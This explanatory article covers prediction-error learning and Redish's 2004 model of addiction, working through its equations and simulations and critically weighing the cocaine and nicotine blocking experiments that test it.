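# Can a learned value function permanently fail to absorb a reward channel?

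## What does it mean for a value function to absorb a reward?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. It is both a family of computer algorithms and a theory of how animals learn, and the two share much of their mathematics. In the most common version, the learner predicts future reward and corrects its prediction whenever events turn out better or worse than predicted. Learning stops once the prediction is right. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed that addictive drugs break this pattern by producing an error that no prediction can cancel. His proposal raises the question of whether a brain or machine that learns this way can receive a reward that its prediction never catches up with.

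A *state* is the situation the learner is in, such as a position on a chessboard or a cage with the light on. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reward* is a number the learner receives after each step, and the learner's task is to collect as much of it as possible over time. Reward may be the sum of several separable sources, each called a *reward channel*. For a rat, food is one channel and the effect of a drug is another. For a language model in training, one channel might be a score from a reward model (a second network that rates answers) and another might be a penalty for length.

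The *value function*, written V, is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from each state. A state that gives no reward may still have a high value because a rewarding state usually follows it.

In many artificial systems one part learns the policy and another part, the *critic*, learns the value function. The critic is useful because raw rewards are a poor guide for updating the policy. Suppose one action in some state earns 10 and another earns 11. An algorithm that strengthened each action in proportion to its reward would strengthen both, and the better one would only slowly become more likely than the other. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, the reward expected in that state, before updating the policy. With a baseline of 10.5, the two actions score −0.5 and +0.5. This score, the *advantage*, is how much better an action turned out than the baseline. Subtracting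 the same baseline from every action reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, because the actions' probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out. The baseline can come from a critic or from an average over several sampled attempts.

### The prediction error

The critic learns from the *prediction error*, written δ. In the form that the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives for the simplest case, it is

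δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The critic then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

The fraction η is the learning rate. (Redish's version of δ also discounts r, by the time spent in the state before it arrives.)

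The term V(s′) lets the critic learn before the final outcome is known. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey. Five minutes later he reaches his car, sees rain, and expects to need another 35 minutes. The error in his first estimate is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, and he can correct it without waiting to get home.

In a second example, a reward becomes fully predicted. On each trial a light comes on, a tone follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 ends the trial. The values of the light and the tone both start at zero, with γ = 1 and η = 0.5.

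| Trial | δ from light to tone | δ at the juice | V(light) afterwards | V(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

On the first trial the juice is entirely unpredicted, and only the tone gains value. From the second trial the light also gains value because it leads to the tone, even though juice never directly follows the light. Both values approach 1 and both errors approach zero. With a smaller γ the light's value would settle lower (at 0.9 for γ = 0.9), but the errors would still approach zero.

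One error remains, when the light comes on. If the wait before the light is long and irregular, almost every moment of it leads only to more waiting, so the value of waiting stays close to zero. When the light appears, δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error has moved from the juice to the earliest event that signals it. If the juice fails to come after training, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

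### Dopamine as a prediction error

Some neurons in the midbrain show this pattern. They release dopamine, a chemical messenger, over wide areas of the brain, and drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine act on dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the equation for δ with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that touched a lever after a light to get juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer triggered one. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, and no outside signal marked the moment.

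This led to the hypothesis that these brief changes in firing carry something like δ to the parts of the brain that learn. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reports that 75 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons respond to unpredicted food or drink. He also argues that if bursts of dopamine are what reinforces behaviour, an everyday reward that is repeated without change will stop reinforcing it, and only growing rewards will continue to.

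Dopamine fits the theory imperfectly. In the table, the error between light and tone grows and then shrinks as learning moves backwards. Dopamine recordings should show a similar bump travelling from reward to cue, but Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, note that one recent experiment found it while others did not. This does not refute the theory, because some variants of the algorithm predict no visible bump. To predict juice two seconds after a light, the brain also needs an internal marker for each moment in between. Cone and colleagues' deeper objection is that standard models assume these markers exist for every cue before the animal has any reason to care about it, whereas the sequences of neural activity that might serve as markers generally appear after training. They propose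 instead that the brain learns its timing signals, and that dopamine release resembles δ without being identical to it. So although an artificial critic computes δ explicitly, in the brain δ is a good approximation that leaves some data unexplained.

### When a reward counts as absorbed

Redish writes that at the end of normal learning, the value function can "compensate for the reward". The change in value cancels the reward, so δ is zero and the estimate stops changing. A reward channel in this state is *absorbed*. An absorbed reward keeps its worth, so the light in the example still has a value of 1, and a learner will still tend to choose it over a cue worth 0.5. Absorption also doesn't mean that pleasure has faded, since δ, as Redish stresses, measures discrepancy and not enjoyment.

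Defining absorption as zero error on every trial would be too strict, because some rewards are random. Suppose that the juice follows the tone on a random half of the trials. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of +0.5 on every rewarded trial and −0.5 on every unrewarded one, however long training continues. If V rose to 1, the rewarded trials would give no error and the unrewarded ones −1, for an average of −0.5, and the updates would pull V back down. At 0.5, the remaining errors are due to chance and average zero, so the critic has nothing more to learn from them.

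So the definition has to use an average. A reward channel is absorbed when, in the situations where the reward can arrive, the prediction error averages zero over rewarded and unrewarded trials together. For a reward of 1 that arrives with probability p, the correct prediction is p. The error is 1 − p on rewarded trials and −p on unrewarded ones, and weighting each by how often it happens gives p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. The average has to cover many trials because V keeps fluctuating when the learning rate is fixed. At η = 0.1, a single rewarded trial raises V from 0.5 to 0.55.

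The average error must include unrewarded trials. On rewarded trials alone, a perfectly trained critic has an average error of 1 − p, which is positive for every uncertain reward and larger for rarer ones. If juice comes one time in ten, the critic's error is +0.9 every time it comes, and an investigator who looked only at those trials might conclude that the critic had learned almost nothing. A critic that really is stuck, with V at 0.3 for a reward that comes half the time, has errors of +0.7 and −0.3, which average +0.2. On rewarded trials alone, its error is smaller than the perfectly trained critic's error for the rare juice.

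A similar false alarm occurs in dopamine research. Fiorillo and colleagues showed macaques five pictures that predicted juice with probabilities from 0 to 1. When delivery was uncertain, activity at the time of the juice was above the resting rate, even averaged over rewarded and unrewarded trials, and months of training did not remove the excess. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, traced it to the limited range neurons have for signalling negative errors. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest. Their firing can rise about 270 per cent above that rate for a good surprise but fall only about 55 per cent below it for a bad one, since it cannot drop below zero. If the recording shrinks negative errors to a fraction d of their size, the average response is p(1 − p)(1 − d) even when the true errors average exactly zero. With p = 0.5 and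 d = 1/6, the value Niv and colleagues used in their simulations, that is about +0.21. This excess comes from how the errors are recorded and need not affect learning. A positive average in measured dopamine activity is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a reward remains unpredicted.

### Blocking

Absorption also affects behaviour, so an experimenter can look for it without measuring δ. The procedure, called *blocking*, goes back to the psychologist Leon Kamin. An animal first learns that cue A, say a light, predicts food. Then A and a new cue B, say a sound, come on together, followed by the same food. When the experimenter later presents B alone, the animal barely responds, even though food has followed B many times.

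Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule that is a close relative of the update above. When several cues are present, the animal's prediction is the sum of their values, and every cue present learns from the one shared error:

ΔV(B) = η[r − (V(A) + V(B))]

and likewise for A. Suppose the food is worth 1. By the end of the first phase V(A) = 1. When B joins, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and B learns nothing. Had the animal met A and B together from the start, with equal learning rates, each would have ended at 0.5.

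The shared sum also predicts over-expectation, an effect that *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes. An animal learns separately that each of two cues predicts one food pellet, then receives both cues together with a single pellet. Its summed prediction is two, so the error is −1, and both cues lose value even though food has followed them on every trial.

Blocking tests absorption because B can gain value only from the error left over after training on A. If training on A stopped early, at V(A) = 0.9, the remaining 0.1 would be split between the cues and B would end at 0.05. If A could never absorb the reward, the error would not run out. A constant error of 0.2 with η = 0.1 would add 0.02 to B on every trial, and after fifty trials B would have the same value as a fully trained cue. Learning about B despite A's earlier training is called *unblocking*.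 It also has more ordinary causes, such as too little training in the first phase or a larger reward in the second, so an experimenter has to rule those out before concluding that the reward can't be absorbed.

The test also needs a control, since an animal might ignore B because it never noticed it. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) includes one. Monkeys first learned that one picture meant juice and another meant none. Each picture was then paired with a new one, and juice followed both pairs equally often. When the new pictures were shown alone, the one that had been paired with the juice picture (the blocked picture) drew a median of 0 milliseconds of anticipatory licking, against 323 for the other (the control picture), though the monkeys had looked at both. Dopamine neurons showed the same difference. Early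 in the paired phase, 9 of 38 neurons responded to the juice when the old picture already predicted it, and 19 of the 38 responded when it did not. Of 85 neurons tested later, 39 fired to the control picture and not to the blocked one, and none did the reverse.

Another explanation of blocking is that the animal does learn about B but responds weakly because A is a much better predictor. Nasser and colleagues report that in some experiments, repeatedly presenting A without food restored responding to B, as expected if this explanation is right, though the evidence overall is contradictory. They cite as evidence against it an experiment in which researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons as the food arrived during the second phase. The rats later responded more to B in a test without stimulation, apparently because the added burst of dopamine served as the missing prediction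 error.

If a drug produces such a burst every time, however well the animal has learned to predict the drug, it should also cause unblocking. Redish made this argument in 2004, predicting that cocaine would not show blocking.

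## How did the 2004 addiction model make drug reward impossible to absorb?

Redish left the prediction error unchanged for ordinary events and altered it only for the step on which a drug arrives. For that step Redish wrote

δ = max(γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(current) + D, D)

V(current) is the value of the state the animal is leaving, such as a cage where it can press a lever, and V(next) is the value of the state it enters when the drug takes effect. R is ordinary reward, the kind that food also gives. The factor γ^d discounts R and V(next) according to d, the time the animal spent in the state it is leaving. D is the extra dopamine that the drug produces by its chemical action. The max takes the larger of the two quantities in the outer brackets.

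Redish simulated a drug with R = 1.0 and D = 0.025, so nearly all of its effect is ordinary reward. That reward explains why people start taking the drug, but the small D has to explain why use later becomes compulsive.

Redish's model separates D from R because cocaine raises dopamine by blocking its removal from the gaps between neurons, and so acts after the neurons have computed their error. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) suggests that D corresponds to bursts of dopamine that follow the concentration of cocaine in the brain, whatever the animal is doing or perceiving at the time. This is a good reason to add D, but it does not justify the max, which Redish assumes and which matters more.

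### With and without the max

If x is the ordinary prediction error, γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(current), then max(x + D, D) equals D + max(x, 0). So in this model, the drug turns every negative error into zero and then adds D.

Suppose γ = 1, the next state is worth 0, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Without the max, δ is 1.025 − V. The value climbs to 1.025 and stops, so the learner absorbs the drug as it would a slightly larger piece of food. This requires the ordinary error to go negative. At V = 1.025 it is −0.025, which cancels D.

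The max prevents that cancellation. Once V has passed 1, the ordinary part of the error counts as zero however high V goes, and δ stays at 0.025. Each receipt of the drug then adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to V, so 400 receipts add 1.

| Receipts | Value of a natural reward (R = 1, D = 0) | Value of the drug without the max | Value of the drug with the max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
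| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 2.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

The positive minimum is an *error floor*, a level below which the prediction error can't fall, however high the prediction. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2012), in *Understanding Addiction as a Pathological State of Multiple Decision Making Processes*, write it as δ ≥ D, which holds while the drug is acting.

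Neither half of the drug's effect would produce this growth alone. V would stop at 1.025 if the drug only added D, and at 1 if it only erased negative errors, because nothing would then push V higher. If the drug still added D but only shrank negative errors to a sixth of their size, the ratio that Niv, Duff and Dayan used for dopamine recordings, V would settle at 1 + 6 × 0.025 = 1.15. To get endless growth from so small a D, the model has to remove negative errors almost completely.

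The max in the equation is best read as applying only when the drug is present. Redish says that the equation reduces to the ordinary one when D is zero, but taken literally it would become max(x, 0), and an animal would never learn anything from a disappointing meal.

On that reading, the floor does not apply when an animal presses the lever and gets no drug, so the error is an ordinary −V. If the drug comes on nine presses out of ten, the average error reaches zero at V = 0.9 × 1.025, or about 0.92, and the learner absorbs the drug reward. If it comes on 99 presses out of 100, the value settles near 2.5, which is far too high but still finite. The value grows without limit only if every press delivers the drug, as it does in many experiments, but that is a narrower case than "addictive drugs" suggests.

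The floor applies at only one step, but it also affects earlier steps. If a light comes on before the lever appears, the value of the light keeps adjusting toward the value of the lever state, which itself keeps changing. With γ = 1, the gap between them settles at D. The learner therefore has a lasting error of 0.025 at the lever as well as at the drug, even though no dopamine is added at the lever and the ordinary equation applies there.

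### Choice and cost in the simulations

Redish had a simulated learner choose repeatedly between a path to the drug and a path to a natural reward, whose size he varied from 0 to 3. The learner chose each path in proportion to the value of the state that path led to. Such a learner reaches a stable balance between two natural rewards, but when one option was the drug, its choices kept shifting toward the drug. For the same alternative reward, it took the drug more often in choices 750 to 1,000 than in choices 250 to 500.

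When the learner values a drug at 1 and a natural reward at 2, it chooses the drug a third of the time. By the arithmetic above, 400 more receipts raise the drug's value to 2, and the learner then chooses it half the time. After another 800, the drug's value is 4 and the learner chooses it two thirds of the time, even though the natural reward is actually larger. Each choice of the drug also raises its value, which makes the next such choice more likely.

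Still, the simulated agent continues to choose a large enough alternative some of the time. Redish connects this with treatment programmes that give people vouchers for staying off cocaine. In his model, vouchers should help at every stage, but most at the beginning.

The max lets the theory of addiction account for the slow shift. As Dezfouli and colleagues point out, without the max a drug's value stabilizes after a few learning steps, so a learner with a long history of use would behave no differently from one with a short history. With the max, even a tiny D eventually produces the shift. Redish could therefore explain a transition from casual to compulsive use without supposing that the brain becomes more sensitive to dopamine.

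To measure the effect of cost, he counted the learner's choices in sessions of fixed length as the cost rose from 0 to 0.5, and expressed each count relative to the count at zero cost. The slope was −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug, so raising the cost by 0.1 removed about 15 per cent and 8 per cent of the original choices, respectively. Economists call demand that responds weakly to price *inelastic*. Drug demand in the model becomes more inelastic with use because the drug's value grows while its cost stays the same. A cost of 0.3 is 30 per cent of a value of 1 but only 10 per cent of a value of 3.

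Some animal evidence fits this pattern. Dezfouli and colleagues describe an experiment by Louk Vanderschuren and Barry Everitt in which a signal for electric shock stopped rats from seeking cocaine after limited exposure to the drug but not after prolonged exposure. The signal deterred rats from seeking sucrose after both limited and prolonged exposure to sucrose.

But growing insensitivity to cost is weak evidence for an error floor in particular. Anything that makes a drug's value rise slowly to a high level will produce it, whether or not the value ever stops rising. In 2004 Redish presented this growing insensitivity as the result that would distinguish his theory from "rational addiction", an economic theory in which users weigh costs and benefits over time and stay addicted because quitting hurts now and the benefits come later. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, a later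 review (Redish, 2021), describes it as something the two theories have in common.

### Predictions that depend on the floor

Blocking is a better test. Redish predicted that cocaine would not show blocking, because the floor keeps the error at D or above when the experimenter adds cue B.

His own numbers, though, don't support so strong a prediction. If the two cues share one error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, B gains 0.0025 on each trial, or 0.125 after fifty trials. In an animal that had met A and B together from the start, B would by then be worth about 0.58. The blocked cue would have roughly a fifth of the control cue's value, which most experimenters would call blocking. For blocking to disappear within a normal experiment, D has to be a sizeable fraction of R, and nothing in the 2004 paper determines that fraction. The first test, on cocaine, found blocking, which is strong evidence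 against a large D but much weaker evidence against a small one.

Redish also predicted that trained animals would show two surges of dopamine with a drug. The response should move to the cue, as it does with food, but also remain at the drug, because the learner can never cancel D. A 2003 study by Paul Phillips and colleagues already supported this prediction. In rats trained to associate a sound and light with cocaine, dopamine rose steeply after both the signal and the drug. Later recordings also found two surges, though in different parts of the same brain region. A surge at the drug shows that the brain isn't cancelling the drug's effect on dopamine, but it doesn't show whether the extra dopamine keeps teaching the animal anything.

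In the model, the dopamine response to a drug cue should keep growing, because it reflects a value that keeps growing. This prediction went untested for a long time. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, still called the persistent positive prediction error the leading hypothesis about drug cues, but found that rats' dopamine neurons responded about equally to a cue for an opioid and a cue for sucrose.

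The model makes a sharper prediction about smaller doses. Suppose an animal has learned that a lever is worth 1, and the experimenter then halves the dose, so that R falls to 0.5 and D to 0.0125. The ordinary error is −0.5, so an ordinary learner would lower the lever's value. In Redish's model, δ is +0.0125 and the value rises. The size of D hardly matters here, because the max determines the direction of the change. In a 2010 experiment of this kind by Marks and colleagues, rats pressed less on the lever that delivered the smaller dose. Redish accepts that this result is inconsistent with his model.

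The max also cancels the effect of anything bad that follows the drug, as Dezfouli and colleagues showed for their own version of the equation. If the drug leads to a shock and V(next) is −5, the ordinary error at the first receipt is 1 − 5 − 0 = −4, but δ is still 0.025. The animal goes on learning to take the drug as if the shock did not exist. If the shock comes before the drug, on a step of its own, the ordinary equation applies and a strong enough shock will keep a new user away. Dezfouli and colleagues doubted that animals would ignore a punishment just because it came after the drug. They suggested replacing the max with something softer, or assuming that the brain learns about punishment through another pathway.

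### Could the value really grow without limit?

Redish called unbounded growth in value "highly unlikely", since the brain has ways of compensating that should limit cocaine's effects, including its effect on value. He also noted that the model leaves out much, including withdrawal, tolerance and the large differences between individuals. He conceded that the model handles the end of drug use badly. When the drug stops coming, the model returns to the ordinary equation, which removes a tenth of the remaining value on each trial. A value of 3.4, which took a thousand receipts to build, would fall below 0.1 in 34 trials, whereas real animals readily return to a habit that seemed to have gone.

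To keep values finite, Redish proposed that dopamine becomes less effective with use. In this variant, every R and every D, for both drugs and natural rewards, is multiplied by 0.99 each time the drug is received. He reports that simulations of this variant gave results similar to the original ones.

In the same example, the drug's value reaches about 0.80 after 23 receipts. The floor then adds a little less each time, and the value levels off at 1.00. Meanwhile, the natural reward shrinks. A learner that keeps sampling the natural reward will revise its value downwards, but the max prevents the learner from lowering the drug's value in the same way. The table compares the two versions, with the drug set against a natural reward that starts out worth 2.

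| Receipts | Original: drug's value | Original: drug's share of choices | Variant: drug's value | Variant: natural reward's value | Variant: drug's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.83 | 1.39 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.16 | 37% | 0.91 | 0.73 | 55% |
| 300 | 1.66 | 45% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 91% |

So the drug takes over faster in the variant, although its value never rises above 1, because choice depends on relative value and the value of everything else falls towards zero. The prediction about choice therefore still holds. The prediction about cost also holds, at least in comparison with natural rewards, since a fixed cost cancels a growing share of a natural reward's value as that value shrinks.

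The decline of natural rewards may even be an advantage. Dezfouli and colleagues criticise the original model because it leaves an addict's response to natural rewards unchanged, whereas studies have found that people addicted to cocaine respond less to money. They are still unconvinced by the shrinking factor because they see no clear purpose for it in decision making, and their own model limits growth differently.

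The predictions about blocking and the second surge hold less well in the variant, because both depend on the absolute size of D. The floor can add a total of only 0.0025 × 100 = 0.25. After 100 receipts with cue A alone, only 0.09 is left for a new cue to gain, however many trials follow, and after 300 receipts only 0.01 is left. A well-trained animal should therefore show nearly complete blocking. The error when the drug arrives fades in the same way, although a probe might still detect a surge if the brain's response to dopamine declines but dopamine release does not.

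The average error in this version approaches zero, so by that measure the learner absorbs the drug. But its prediction is still wrong, because the drug's value stays at 1.00 while the reward it delivers falls almost to zero. As long as the drug keeps coming, the max prevents the negative errors that would lower that value.

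## Do animals learn to expect cocaine and nicotine?

Three experiments on rats bear directly on Redish's model. Two used blocking, one with cocaine and one with nicotine, and the third gave rats less cocaine than they had learned to expect. Both cocaine experiments produced evidence against the model. Redish cites the nicotine experiment as support for the model, but its detailed results support it much less than its abstract suggests.

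### Two experiments with cocaine

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) ran the first blocking test in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. Their rats worked for injections of cocaine, and at first only a tone accompanied the drug. The researchers then added a light to the tone. Contrary to Redish's prediction, the tone blocked learning about the light, as a tone that predicted food would have.

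Both blocking experiments measured learning through *conditioned reinforcement*. A rat will press a lever that produces only a light or a sound if that cue has come to signal a reward, and the amount of pressing shows roughly how much the rat values the cue. *Elements of a compound elicit little conditioned reinforcement* (Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1962 experiment in which Egger and Miller turned on a tone, then a light, and ended both as food arrived. The rats later pressed for the tone but not for the light, which was redundant because the tone already signaled food, so the measure can detect redundancy. However, after training with two cues together, either cue alone supports little pressing, as the paper's title says. A rat might therefore not press for a light simply because the light had always appeared with another cue.

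Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested a different prediction in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. They trained rats to press two levers that delivered the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. The removed lever kept its value, so it served as a baseline for the lever that stayed.

Suppose the researchers halve the dose from one lever. An ordinary learner that chose between the levers in proportion to their values would eventually pick the weaker one a third of the time. In Redish's model, the weaker lever would gain value. With D at 0.0125 and a learning rate of 0.2, fifty presses would raise its value from 1 to 1.125, and the learner would pick it 53 per cent of the time.

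The rats came to prefer the weaker lever less. This is the most damaging of the three results because the direction of the predicted change doesn't depend on the size of D. The rats evidently learned from a dose that was worse than expected, even while cocaine was acting on their dopamine. The max in Redish's equation rules out such learning. But the result is consistent with the version without the max, in which the drug's value ends up slightly too high and then stops growing.

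Preference is also better evidence here than the rate of pressing. Redish describes models in which a rat presses to keep the amount of cocaine in its body near a set level. Such a rat might press faster when each dose is smaller, without valuing the lever any more.

### The nicotine experiment

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that nicotine was a better drug than cocaine for testing whether a drug can prevent blocking. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, but it also makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine strengthens these neurons' brief bursts of firing, which seem to carry the prediction error.

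The researchers fitted 134 rats with intravenous lines and included 121 of them in the final analysis. Each rat received either food pellets or nicotine as its reward. In each of ten daily sessions, a light or a tone came on fifteen times, for ten seconds each time. In the blocked groups this first cue came with the reward, and in the control groups the cue and the reward came at different times. In four more sessions, a second cue always came with the reward. The blocked groups received the second cue together with the first, while the control groups received it without the first. The blocked groups therefore had 150 pairings of the first cue with the reward, followed by 60 pairings of both cues with the reward.

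In the test, pressing one lever turned on a cue for five seconds, and pressing the other did nothing. The score is the share of presses on the first lever, so 0.5 means no preference.

| Group | Rats | Score for the old cue | Score for the added cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, blocked | 32 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Food, control | 26 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine, blocked | 29 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Nicotine, control | 34 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

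With food, blocked rats scored 0.10 lower than controls for the added cue, a barely statistically significant difference. With nicotine, they scored 0.02 higher, well within chance. Jaffe and colleagues concluded from this contrast that nicotine, unlike food, resists blocking.

But a significant effect in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. That requires comparing the gap of 0.10 for food directly with the gap of −0.02 for nicotine. Jaffe and colleagues made this comparison and got p = 0.08, which is suggestive at best. If food and nicotine worked alike, a difference between the gaps at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

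A worse problem is that the nicotine controls showed no measurable learning about the added cue either. They had no old cue to interfere, yet they scored 0.55 for the added cue and 0.56 for a cue that had never been paired with nicotine. Blocking means learning less than the controls do, so this comparison could not have detected it, whatever the drug does to dopamine.

Sixty pairings were probably too few. Even the old cue, which had accompanied nicotine 210 times in the blocked group before the test, scored only 0.68. Jaffe and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a longer second phase. Drug cues can be slow to acquire value in other experiments too. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* (Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar, 2011), rats would press a lever for cues that had accompanied cocaine in 24 sessions, but not after only 3 sessions.

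The food result is also ambiguous. Blocked rats met the added cue only together with the old cue, while control rats met it without the old cue. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, two new cues that share a reward end up with half the value each, so some of the 0.10 gap could come from this sharing rather than from the old cue's earlier training. Some could also come from the drawback that Gonzalez and colleagues point out. A control group that met both cues for the first time, together, in the second phase would have separated these explanations from blocking.

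### What the high responders did

Accounts of the nicotine experiment differ on which rats lacked blocking. In their abstract, Jaffe and colleagues attribute the absence of blocking to nicotine-rewarded animals in general, but in their discussion they say it may be limited to "high responders". Redish gives the narrower version in a 2021 review, writing that most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine, while the high responders to nicotine showed blocking with food but not with nicotine.

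The full results don't support either version. The nicotine rats as a group showed no sign of blocking, but their controls had learned nothing, so it is equally wrong to say that most of the nicotine rats blocked normally. No rat received both food and nicotine, so none could have shown blocking with food but not with nicotine.

The high responders were the seven rats in the top quarter of the blocked nicotine group, ranked by their score for the old cue. They scored 0.91 for the old cue and 0.74 for the added one. The top eight food rats scored 0.92 and 0.66. The drop between cues was significant for food but not for nicotine, and Jaffe and colleagues took this as strong support for Redish. They made the same inference as before, now from seven nicotine rats. A drop of 0.17 in seven rats gives a p-value of about 0.08, which doesn't show that the drop is absent. The two groups' scores for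 the added cue differ by only 0.08, which is small compared with the variation between individual rats.

Jaffe and colleagues also did not report a comparison with high-responding controls, which a test of blocking requires. We would expect a drop from the old cue to the added cue anyway, because the old cue had 150 more pairings.

The way the high responders were picked raises a further doubt. Each rat had the same working lever in both tests, so a rat that preferred that lever regardless of the cue could score high for both cues. This may matter more with nicotine, where the cues had little effect on behaviour. The lowest quarter of the nicotine rats scored 0.40 for the old cue, so they pressed the useless lever more often than the working one.

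Among the nicotine rats, high responders scored well above low responders for the added cue (0.74 against 0.50), whereas with food the two kinds of rat scored about the same (0.65 and 0.66). This difference is worth following up, because rats that respond strongly to nicotine may attach value to redundant cues. They might do so without any permanent error, though. Nicotine seems to make cues in general more powerful, as in the experiments reported in *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, and a stronger response to every cue could look like a failure of blocking. Blocking also fails at times for ordinary reasons. In its review of the mammal literature, *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect in rats.

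### How strong were the blocking tests?

The table estimates how large a difference an experiment would need to detect to test the model. The estimates are rough calculations from Redish's equation, not experimental results. They use his D of 0.025 for a drug whose ordinary reward is 1, and the learning rate of 0.2 from the example with two levers. Once the old cue fully predicts the drug, each further pairing adds 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005 to the added cue's value. The table compares this with a control cue that is paired with the drug the same number of times, with no other cue present. The last column repeats the comparison with D = 0.1.

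| Pairings with both cues | Added cue's value (D = 0.025) | Control cue's value (D = 0.025) | Added cue as a share of control (D = 0.025) | Same share with D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 10% | 34% |
| 60 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 25% | 60% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 52% | 84% |
| 500 | 2.50 | 3.42 | 73% | 93% |

Jaffe and colleagues used 60 pairings. Even if the model were exactly right, with this D their added cue should have had only a quarter of the control cue's value, which anyone would call blocking. A complete absence of blocking would have contradicted the model's prediction.

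Their experiment was also far too small to reliably distinguish a cue with a quarter of the control cue's value from a worthless one. Suppose nicotine had worked as well as food, so that the control cue scored 0.69, or 0.19 above an even split, and that this excess is proportional to value. A cue with a quarter of the value would then score about 0.05 above an even split. Individual scores in the nicotine groups had a standard deviation of about 0.20, so an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that cue from a worthless one would require roughly 250 rats per group. The blocked nicotine group had 29. With D = 0.1, about 50 rats per group would be enough.

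In the cocaine experiment, each injection a rat earned with the tone and light on counts as one pairing. The earlier training with the tone alone hardly affects the prediction, as long as the tone came to predict the drug fully. After 20 injections with both cues, the light would have a tenth of the value it would have had alone, and after 200 it would have about half. If D were a quarter of the ordinary reward, the light would have over 80 per cent of the control's value after 60 injections, so the blocking that Panlilio and colleagues found is good evidence against a D that large. It is only weak evidence about a D of 0.025 unless the rats took several hundred injections with both cues.

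### Could the model be true of only some rats?

In reply to the two cocaine results, Redish argues that most of the animals in such experiments are not addicted. When a drug becomes harder to get, most rats take less of it, and only a small proportion keep up their intake. He notes that a similar proportion of human users become addicted. Perhaps ordinary rats just keep the drug in their bodies at a comfortable level, and only the vulnerable minority have learned values that keep growing.

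Averages could hide a minority like this. If one rat in five failed to block at all and the other four blocked completely, the added cue's average value would be a fifth of the control cue's. A D of 0.025 in every rat would give nearly the same average after 60 pairings, so we would need individual scores to tell the two cases apart.

Some of the evidence that rats differ in this way comes from choice experiments. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) gave 43 rats a choice between two levers eight times a day. One lever delivered 0.25 mg of intravenous cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to saccharin-sweetened water. The rats sampled each lever twice before choosing. Most chose saccharin. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a later series of experiments from the same line of work, describes cocaine's relative value as surprisingly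 low for the large majority of rats.

Yet many experiments have found that rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin. These experiments use a *progressive ratio*, in which each reward requires more lever presses than the last (one, then two, then four) until the rat gives up. Redish explains the difference by proposing that the two procedures use different decision systems in the brain. A direct choice may engage planning, in which the rat considers what each lever will deliver, while repeated pressing may engage habit, and the two systems may value cocaine differently. This distinction could also reconcile his theory with the dose experiment, since a rat that plans could avoid the weaker lever even if its habit system kept raising that lever's value. Redish doesn't make this argument, and it would need its own test.

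Rats' preference for saccharin over the drug is robust under the usual conditions, but it also depends on the terms of the choice. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (2025) reports that researchers can shift rats towards the drug by changing its dose, the work required to earn either reward, or the delay before the non-drug reward arrives.

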